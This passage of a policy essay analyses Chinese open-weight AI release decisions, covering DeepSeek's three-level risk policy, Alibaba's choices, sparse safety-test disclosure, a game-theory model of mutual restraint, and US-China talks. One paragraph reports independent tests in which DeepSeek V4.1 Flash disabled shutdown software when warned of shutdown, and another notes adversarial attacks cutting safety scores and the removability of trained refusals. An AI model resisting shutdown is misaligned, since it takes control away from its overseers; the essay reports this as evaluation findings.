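But this explains the solar entries better than the ones on open models. American manufacturers that need Chinese solar technology may press Washington to make concessions. The Trump administration has considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, so it would hardly suffer if Beijing stopped supplying them. American start-ups that build on Qwen would suffer, but they have much less influence. The promise of automatic licences for open-source releases also weakens any threat to cut off supply.

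Concern about misuse therefore convincingly explains the bans on malicious-code tools and pathogen techniques, but it is at most a minor motive for the controls on frontier models. Until the rules are final, the best sign that this is changing would be an exception to automatic licensing for models that show dangerous hacking or biological ability in tests. Beijing would give up little by adding one, since companies would already have to file before publishing and most open models would still be licensed immediately.

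## What the companies have done, and how to read it

Beijing's draft export rules make no exception for open models that prove dangerous in tests, but DeepSeek has adopted one for itself. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, which allows it to keep a model's weights private if it considers the risk too high. The company hasn't closed any particular model, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out. Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its best models private, but probably for commercial reasons.

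### DeepSeek's three levels

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. Loss of control isn't misuse, because it can cause harm that nobody intended. If DeepSeek withheld a model for resisting shutdown, that would be weak evidence that fear of hackers or terrorists can stop a release.

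In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. The table combines accounts from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
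| 1 | Below the best open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| 2 | Equal to the best open-weight model or better, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee, which considers releasing the model in stages |
| 3 | Equal to the leading closed models or better | An analysis against the red lines, the committee's approval, and a written record showing a sufficient safety margin |

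A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek's precautions. If a level 3 model does not have a sufficient margin, DeepSeek will not publish its weights.

DeepSeek grades each area separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with unremarkable general scores could therefore still reach level 3 in hacking.

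Offering hosted access to a model and publishing its weights require separate approvals, so DeepSeek could sell access without publishing the weights. Before publishing them, it must also test the model without the filters that protect its online service.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned and released a week before the policy, shows how much the filters matter. When testers tried to trick the model and adapted their attacks to its responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but a criminal with a private copy can run the model without them.

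Testing without filters could still underestimate the danger, because the model keeps its trained refusals, which users can remove. ChinaTechNews and TechNode describe tests with the filters off, but neither mentions DeepSeek retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Concordia worked through DeepSeek's API, so it couldn't retrain the model.

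### A model six months behind

Suppose the leading closed models score 70 out of 100 on a hacking test, up from 60 six months ago, and the best open model scores 50. DeepSeek then finishes a model that scores 60. It is six months behind the leaders but ahead of every open model, so it is at level 2. The ethics committee could still refuse to approve the release, but the rule against publishing without a documented safety margin doesn't apply.

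Most models from a fast follower would be in this position or a safer one. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier, and the lag in hacking ability is generally longer. A follower reaches level 3 only if it catches up completely in at least one risk area.

The model's level can also change while the model stays the same. In the table, all the scores are invented.

| Situation | Best open model | Leading closed models | DeepSeek's model | Level |
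|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 70 | 60 | 2 |
| A rival publishes a stronger model | 65 | 70 | 60 | 1 |
| The leaders keep their best models off public services, and DeepSeek compares only with public ones | 50 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| DeepSeek catches up | 50 | 70 | 72 | 3 |
| The leaders then improve | 50 | 80 | 72 | 2 |

If Moonshot published a stronger model the week before DeepSeek's planned release, DeepSeek's model would drop to level 1 and no longer need the committee's approval. This makes some sense, because attackers could use Moonshot's model instead, so DeepSeek's would add little harm. But the policy would no longer require DeepSeek to compare its own model with the red lines. If Moonshot had made a mistake, DeepSeek could publish something nearly as dangerous after only an ordinary assessment.

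A model's risk level depends on which closed models count as the leaders. ChinaTechNews describes them as models available through an API, whereas IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* says that level 3 begins at the global frontier. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted users, so it is a frontier model that most people can't buy. A model six months behind the frontier in December 2026 would be about as good at hacking as Mythos 5 was when Anthropic released it in June. That model would be at level 2 if DeepSeek counts the restricted American models, which have improved since then, but could be at level 3 if it counts only models on public services.

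The comparison with public models better fits the aim of preventing misuse, since a criminal who can't get Mythos 5 can't use it as a substitute. But this comparison would also make DeepSeek's policy stricter whenever American companies restricted access to their own models. DeepSeek's testers can't switch off Anthropic's filters, so they might rate even a public model such as Fable 5 too low in hacking and biology. They could use published scores for the unfiltered models instead, which would raise the threshold for level 3 again.

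A model's level also depends on the test. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at building attacks. If DeepSeek had made GLM-5.3 and compared it with Mythos 5, the model would have reached level 3 on finding flaws but only level 2 on building attacks.

DeepSeek's current models don't come close to causing this dilemma. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was less dangerous than both the best open models and the best closed ones in all five areas it tested (it separated chemistry from biology). The model would therefore probably be at level 1 under the new policy, which carries DeepSeek's lightest requirements. But such a model can still be of real use to an attacker. Concordia also found that V4 Pro 0813 helps people exploit software flaws, though it can't complete an attack on a live target by itself, and that it beats human baselines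 on some biology tests.

### DeepSeek judges its own margin

The ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global, they come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases. That should make it harder for a product manager with a launch date to influence the test results, but both teams still work for the same company.

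DeepSeek sets no numerical limit for a sufficient margin. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek says in the policy that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on international discussions that are still at an early stage. That is understandable, given how hard these risks are to measure. But the committee is left with a lot of discretion and must also weigh misuse against the benefits of open weights to people who defend computer systems, so two honest committees could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

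Outsiders will see only part of the reasoning. DeepSeek must state in each future model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. But it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the margin for a level 3 model, and a model it withheld might never have public documentation. DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, so it could change the levels before any model reaches level 3.

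METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies, none of them Chinese, that had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025. The policies METR studied set thresholds for particular abilities, such as whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons. These thresholds stay the same when a rival publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek's red lines could work the same way, but its policy requires an analysis against them only from level 2 upwards.

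The policy may have purposes besides preventing misuse. Its four areas match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and both use the term "systemic risk", so DeepSeek may want a document to show European regulators and customers. Withholding weights could also make the company money. Inc. Russia, a business news site, notes that it could make corporate customers more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud services, although they could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot.

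The commercial explanation fits DeepSeek less well than it would fit most companies. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors earlier in the year that he saw little to gain from closed models, and the company could have closed its models for profit without writing a safety policy first. The policy allows DeepSeek to withhold a dangerous model, but Inc. Russia reports that the company could also delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. Limiting abilities resembles what Tencent and Moonshot did in the autumn.

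### Alibaba's changes of course

Accounts of Alibaba's policy can seem contradictory because the Qwen name covers dozens of models of very different sizes. A headline that Alibaba has "opened" or "closed" Qwen may be true of only some of them.

| Model | When | What Alibaba did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, in nearly every size | From April 2025 | Published them |
| Qwen3-Max, the largest of that generation | 2025 | Kept them private |
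| Qwen 3.7 | The latest model in mid-July 2026 | Kept them private |
| The successor to Qwen 3.7 | 19 July 2026 | Promised to publish them |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Early December 2026 | Published them |

The successor was presumably Qwen 3.8, and Alibaba seems to have kept its promise. Webster reported that Alibaba wanted a share of the revenue other companies earned from hosting Qwen 3.8 models, which they could do only if they had the weights.

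TechNode listed the open release of Qwen4-35B-A3B among its stories of 4 December. Its name suggests that the model has 35 billion parameters, less than 1 per cent of the size of the models Alibaba said in September it was planning. The release therefore doesn't show whether Alibaba will publish the largest Qwen4 model. It is consistent with both complete openness and Alibaba's older pattern of giving away the smaller models and selling access to the largest.

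Cloud revenue explains that pattern well. If the weights are private, a company that wants Alibaba's best model has to use Alibaba's servers, and may then buy storage and other services there. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max's weights private before Mythos existed, and continued to sell hosted access to the model. Its promise, two days after Xi's speech, to open the successor to Qwen 3.7 looks more like a response to politics.

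The case for a safety motive is weaker. Qwen 3.7 was Alibaba's latest model three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, so concern about hacking could have played some part. But Alibaba then promised to publish the next model, which it presumably expected to be stronger. If Alibaba had kept Qwen 3.7 private because of hacking, it should have been at least as worried about the successor, unless it had found a way to make that model safer. Actualno reports that Alibaba has since released models with reduced hacking ability, but this may only mean that it prefers weakening a model to withholding it.

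Alibaba would also lose less than Moonshot by keeping a model private, because it owns one of China's largest clouds and can serve many users itself. Even a small risk of misuse could therefore lead it to do so. But for the same reason, Alibaba keeping a model private is only weak evidence that it worries about misuse. The evidence would be much stronger if Moonshot, which is short of chips, kept a model private for six months.

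### Few published tests

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments on safety testing and transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They have published few test results since. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 (3.6 per cent) and no safety disclosure at all for 813, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

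Only nine models, about one in 95, had test results by launch day. For open-weight models, this is the most important figure, because results that appear a month later can help warn defenders but are too late to stop the release.

The 3.6 per cent figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. According to Arab48, an Arabic news site, SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. If a company released ten sizes and tested only the largest, the other nine would count as having no results. Many of the models from 2021 or 2022 were also too weak to help a hacker or a terrorist much. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, which publish safety reports for some of their major models but might also score poorly if every small version were counted.

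More worryingly, it also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and loss of control. Small versions and old models can't explain this finding, since it concerns the most capable models, where tests matter most.

Companies may have run tests they didn't publish. In September 2025 a person familiar with DeepSeek said it had evaluated its models for frontier risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025). Less than three months later, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model. DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 without reporting it, or not tested it at all. Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but said this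 didn't excuse skipping the tests.

The record improved a little in October 2026. The Beijing safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without money or special access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, but this fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The tests mostly concerned the model's own behaviour, so they provide little evidence of how much it would help a criminal.

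Concordia's assessment in November did cover hacking, biology and loss of control. DeepSeek paid for it, but agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. Such an assessment is close to what SemiAnalysis had found missing. But Concordia's appeared more than three months after the date in the model's name, 13 August, so it could hardly have influenced the decision to release the model. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates companies on safety, the Future of Life Institute judges that Z.ai has also been more open than its Chinese competitors.

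### Telling safety from commerce

A company that keeps a model's weights private will probably say it did so for safety, because that sounds better than profit. Readers can judge that claim by the company's other decisions.

A company worried about misuse should be able to show what worried it. It could publish the model's scores on tests of hacking or biology without publishing the dangerous answers, and let an outside group such as Concordia repeat the tests. For comparison, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, as Transformer notes. It later published its reasons for thinking the model was safe enough to release. Alarming test results aren't proof of good motives, though, since publishing them also advertises how capable the model is.

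How the company treats its paying customers is probably more revealing. If it says a model is too dangerous to publish, it should also check who uses the hosted version and block dangerous requests. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and gave up whatever it could have earned from a general release. A company that withholds the weights but sells the model's full hacking ability to anyone who pays is protecting its revenue more than the public. Hosted access and weight releases don't need identical rules, because a developer can monitor how a hosted model is used and cut off users. But DeepSeek's separate approvals would be more convincing if a level 3 rating in hacking also limited what its hosted customers could do.

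Which models a company withholds can also indicate its motive. A small model that is unusually good at hacking but earns little would be a strong test of whether the company withholds models for safety, since it would have little other reason to keep that one private. Alibaba has so far withheld the large models that are worth the most to its cloud business. Large models also tend to be the most dangerous, so either profit or safety could explain its choice.

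Finally, a company that withholds a model for safety would be expected to publish it once the danger has fallen, for example when maintainers have repaired the flaws it can exploit or when attackers can easily get the same ability elsewhere. A company that withholds a model for revenue would wait until it stopped attracting customers. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after its two-week delay, though much of the software the model could attack remained unrepaired.

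A year after a model's launch, stronger models have usually taken its customers and given attackers better options. Releasing the weights at that point would fit either a commercial or a safety motive for having withheld them. The evidence for a safety motive would be stronger if the company had said, when it withheld the model, what would have to change before it published the weights, and then kept its word while the model was still earning money.

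## Whether restraint would hold if others kept releasing

Withholding a dangerous model protects people only until another company publishes one equally good at the dangerous task. If DeepSeek held back and a rival didn't, DeepSeek would lose users to the rival while preventing very little harm. It would then have good reason to publish too, and so would every other developer that had held back.

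### A game between two states

Suppose two states each have a near-frontier model, and each decides whether to let its developer publish the weights. A state that releases gains 3 points in users, prestige and influence. If either state releases, criminals everywhere get the dangerous ability and both states lose 4 points. A second release does no further harm, because the criminals already have that ability.

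The table lists state A's payoff first, then state B's. In the last column, a state that releases alone gains 5 points instead of 3, because no other open model competes for its users. All the numbers are invented.

| State A | State B | Lone releaser gains 3 | Lone releaser gains 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds | Withholds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Releases | Withholds | −1, −4 | 1, −4 |
| Withholds | Releases | −4, −1 | −4, 1 |
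| Releases | Releases | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

When a lone releaser gains 3 points, mutual restraint is stable, because a state that broke it would gain 3 but lose 4, ending at −1 instead of 0. Mutual release is also stable, because a state that stopped releasing would give up its 3 points and still lose 4, falling from −1 to −4. Both states would prefer mutual restraint, but each has to trust the other to withhold too.

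Withholding is the better choice only for a state that is confident the others will withhold too. A state that releases gets −1 whatever the other does. A state that withholds gets 0 if the other also withholds and −4 if the other releases, so withholding is better only if the other is more than 75 per cent likely to withhold. If more states could release, all of them would have to withhold. With five others deciding independently, each must be about 94 per cent likely to withhold, and with ten, about 97 per cent.

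When a lone releaser gains 5, each state does better by releasing, whatever the other does. It scores 1 instead of 0 if the other withholds, and −1 instead of −4 if the other releases. Both states therefore release and end up at −1, although both would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain the other will withhold still does better by releasing. Only enforcement would help. A penalty of more than 1 point for releasing would make mutual restraint stable again, and a penalty of more than 3 would make withholding the better choice even after the other state had released. Blame for an attack could act as a penalty if investigators could trace the model.

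The second version probably describes companies better, since the developer of the only open model in its class gets all the attention. But fear of a pandemic could change the payoffs. If a release lowered each state's payoff by 20 points instead of 4, releasing alone would be a very bad choice even with a gain of 5, and a state would do better to withhold if it saw more than about a 17 per cent chance that the other would too. This fits a suggestion in Anthropic's July 2026 statement that limited cooperation with China on AI and biological weapons may be possible, because preventing them is also in China's interest.

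### The other possible releasers

If one Chinese developer held back its models, its Chinese rivals would be the most likely to undo that restraint by releasing similar ones. Beijing can prevent this by ordering Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all to hold back models above a certain capability level, so that none of them would have to fear losing customers to the others. A voluntary policy like DeepSeek's doesn't provide that assurance.

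Beijing has no such power over foreign developers. In the United States, Amazon, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI have published open-weight models, as have smaller organisations such as the Allen Institute for AI. So have Mistral in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models. In the autumn of 2026, the American testing centre CAISI rated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and none of these developers seems to have had a comparable one. If China had stopped releasing models then, the halt would have mattered until a foreign developer caught up.

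Foreign developers can catch up partly by using Chinese weights. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A well-funded company in Paris or Abu Dhabi could try to improve on weights Z.ai has already published.

These developers don't share a standard for what is too dangerous to publish. *Beyond the Binary* noted in July 2025 that Meta had published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral had published a framework for moderating users' inputs but nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities. When many developers judge similar models independently, the most optimistic one determines whether such a model is published. If ten developers each have a 10 per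 cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65 per cent.

*Model Panic*, from R Street, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, goes further and argues that restricting one model doesn't contain a capability at all. It cites security firms that reproduced some of Mythos's results by running several older open models together, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which says its Fugu system matches Mythos and Fable by a similar method. If that is right, withholding the next model would protect people less than it seems to, even if nobody else released anything. But Sakana is describing its own product, and in the best-known attempt to reproduce Mythos's findings with small models, the security company Aisle gave those models a lot of help.

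### What the other governments want

The European Union's AI Act excuses developers of open models from some paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Developers of those models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft export rules. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the European threshold.

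These duties make a release slower and more expensive but don't forbid it. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the EU's voluntary code of practice concentrates on safeguards before release because developers can hardly monitor an open model afterwards. Mistral, which has reportedly committed to the code, could follow every European rule and still publish a model that undid the effect of China's restraint.

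The American government has encouraged open models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 credited open models with "geostrategic value" and promised a supportive environment for them. The United States puts no restrictions on open models, the paper adds, but the government is worried about Chinese ones.

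### The American fight over open weights

Kimi K3 prompted US officials to turn that worry into proposals. According to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays Axios reporting, the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology. In July 2026 officials looked for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, such as procurement rules and security warnings. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* adds that some officials suggested declaring a national emergency to restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models.

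Officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. The accusation was weak because, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out, Fable 5 had probably come out too late to have any effect on K3.

American companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral and, after some delay, OpenAI.

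The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many independent researchers will find and fix more flaws than a few closed companies would. They warn that relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure. They ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power.

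The letter doesn't mention China, although the threat to Chinese models prompted it. Many signatories make money from open models, including cloud companies such as DigitalOcean that host them. CrowdStrike also signed, and later traced the campaign in which hackers used DeepSeek's model against more than 200 organisations. A security company can reasonably want open models for its own work and still worry about who else has them.

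Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei's statement calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He says banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wants the US government to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks tests should settle the question.

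Just Security's commentary describes this as an indirect way to remove Anthropic's open competitors, since accusations of distillation could justify banning only Chinese models. Anthropic would benefit if Moonshot had fewer chips. But Amodei is right that a ban on business use wouldn't stop criminals from using the models, and the commentary also supports his proposal to test all capable models. Its version would let Chinese models that passed into the American market.

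By mid-November, the US government had not taken punitive action against Chinese companies over their open-weight models. It was considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, The Straits Times reports. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. More American open models would mean more developers outside China whose releases could undo its restraint.

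### What American pressure does to Chinese restraint

Restrictions on using Chinese models would reduce what China gains from releasing them openly. DoorDash, an American food delivery company, routes some internal tasks through Moonshot's Kimi, and in October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. If American companies had to stop using such models, Moonshot and Alibaba would gain fewer customers and less prestige from publishing their weights.

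Suppose American restrictions cut a lone releaser's gain in the game from 5 to 3.5. Releasing alone would then yield −0.5 instead of 1, and mutual restraint would be stable. But restrictions wouldn't persuade China to hold back while others released, because once someone else has released, any gain above zero makes releasing the better choice. American restrictions also wouldn't affect users in Kenya or Indonesia, and Beijing might then try harder to win them over.

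Pressure can also make restraint look like surrender. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American demands to restrict open models as a backdoor way to hold back Chinese AI. Semafor reported that when Washington threatened sanctions on Chinese AI firms in July, Beijing promised to retaliate. Suppose the loss of face from withholding under threat would lower Beijing's payoff by 2 points. Even in the version where a lone releaser gains only 3, Beijing would then get −2 at best from withholding and −1 from releasing. A Chinese official who privately wanted to withhold a dangerous model would find it easier to do so if Washington said nothing about it.

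Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that if Washington stopped American developers from publishing weights, the rest of the world would build on Chinese models, which accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. A supporter of openness in Beijing could likewise argue that China should keep releasing models because America might not stop. R Street expects that China would suffer the same harm as America if it restricted its own models.

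American chip controls can delay a Chinese model whether or not anyone in China wants to withhold it. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, better defences against distillation had already slowed the model's development, and the new rule could delay its release until 2027. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but that could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

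Longer gaps would give defenders more time to repair their systems but would also make Chinese restraint harder to recognise. If Kimi K4 hasn't appeared by the spring of 2027, the most likely reason will be that Moonshot couldn't finish training it, even if the company cites safety. A company short of chips also has more reason to publish a model once it is finished, since other companies can then run it for users.

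The effect may also be temporary. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated with Vice Premier He Lifeng beforehand, said the next step was to define protocols for the worst threats, including the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors (Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead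 of Washington summit*).

Bessent said in May that the aim was to keep such actors from getting the models. Taken literally, that rules out publishing a dangerous model's weights, since anyone can download them. But neither government has publicly committed to withholding a model.

When the governments announced the channel, they didn't say when it would open, which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted. In November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). At that month's summit in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision made with AI, but neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed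 to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also opposed global rules on AI during the trip, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to use the dialogue to explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities and reduces the risks, not to negotiate. They would keep open-source policy and chip controls out of it. Each government would then act for its own reasons, without waiting for concessions from the other. MacCarthy and Schonander call this "parallel" action, a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan.

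Exchanging test results could be very useful if a state would lose by releasing a model while the other withholds, because it could convince each state that the other sees the same danger and will probably withhold too. If a state would gain by releasing alone, the exchange won't stop either from releasing, and a state might even learn from it that its rival is about to leave the market open.

### Shared tests and a common threshold

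Shared tests would at least let the two governments argue about the same facts. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, so foreign testers can learn something useful about a model without its weights. Beijing might refuse to let an American agency decide whether a Chinese model is safe, which is why Just Security's commentary on testing suggests a neutral international body. The commentary also notes that China already makes developers submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the Chinese public, although that review mainly covers political content.

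A common threshold should be based on a fixed ability, such as building a working attack on up-to-date software without expert help. DeepSeek's levels depend partly on what rivals have published, so one careless release can loosen the rules for the next model. A fixed threshold would prevent that, but it would require a state to keep withholding its model after someone else had published an equally dangerous one, when withholding would achieve little. Few governments would accept this for long, so an agreement would need rules for what happens after a breach.

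An agreement to withhold models would also need members beyond China and the United States. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection on non-state actors, considers cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient. He argues that controls on nuclear weapons worked partly because governments could guard a few scarce materials, whereas AI models and computing power are spread across private companies in many countries. Washington and Beijing could put a lot of pressure on a developer in Abu Dhabi that depends on American chips, but less on one that already had enough chips.

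*Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem*, from the newsletter Free Systems, similarly argues that voluntary industry rules are more credible if enough companies take part to prevent free-riding and if staying out puts a company at a disadvantage. Kimi K3 came out the same week Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body to test frontier models. Without Chinese participation, such a body could restrain American companies while Chinese ones published similar models. But the newsletter also raises the possibility that China will become more reluctant to release models once they are truly dangerous.

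### Releases are visible, thefts are not

Checking whether a state has kept a promise not to publish model weights is unusually easy. A developer that wants people to use its open model has to tell them where to find it, so the other government will know within hours. Without sending inspectors to a laboratory, that government can then download the model, switch off the safeguards and test whether it exceeds the agreed threshold. A limit on what states build in secret would be harder to check. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the Brookings collection, expects AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons because computers lack their large, distinctive physical footprint, but that problem does not apply to published models.

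By the time Washington confirmed that a Chinese release broke an agreement, thousands of people could have copies of the model. Washington could punish China and perhaps deter the next release, but it could not recall those copies.

Leaks and thefts are much harder to detect. Copying Kimi K4 would leave the original in place, so Moonshot might not notice the theft for months, if ever. A foreign intelligence service would keep its copy secret, and a criminal gang that had bought one might too. Attackers could then use the model even if both governments kept their promises.

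If stolen weights appear online, outsiders may not be able to tell who posted them. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving the weights to approved researchers. If a withheld Chinese model appeared the same way, the US government would have to guess whether a thief, a careless partner or the developer itself was responsible. A company that wanted the benefits of a release without the blame could even stage a leak, though it would struggle to win customers for a model it claimed was stolen.

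An agreement to withhold would therefore need rules on securing the weights. Those rules would be harder to verify than a ban on publishing, since neither country will let the other inspect its best companies' servers. The new incident channel could help if Beijing used it to warn Washington of a theft before the attacks began. But Beijing would then have to admit that one of its leading companies had lost its most valuable model, and the two governments haven't said whether a theft counts as an incident.
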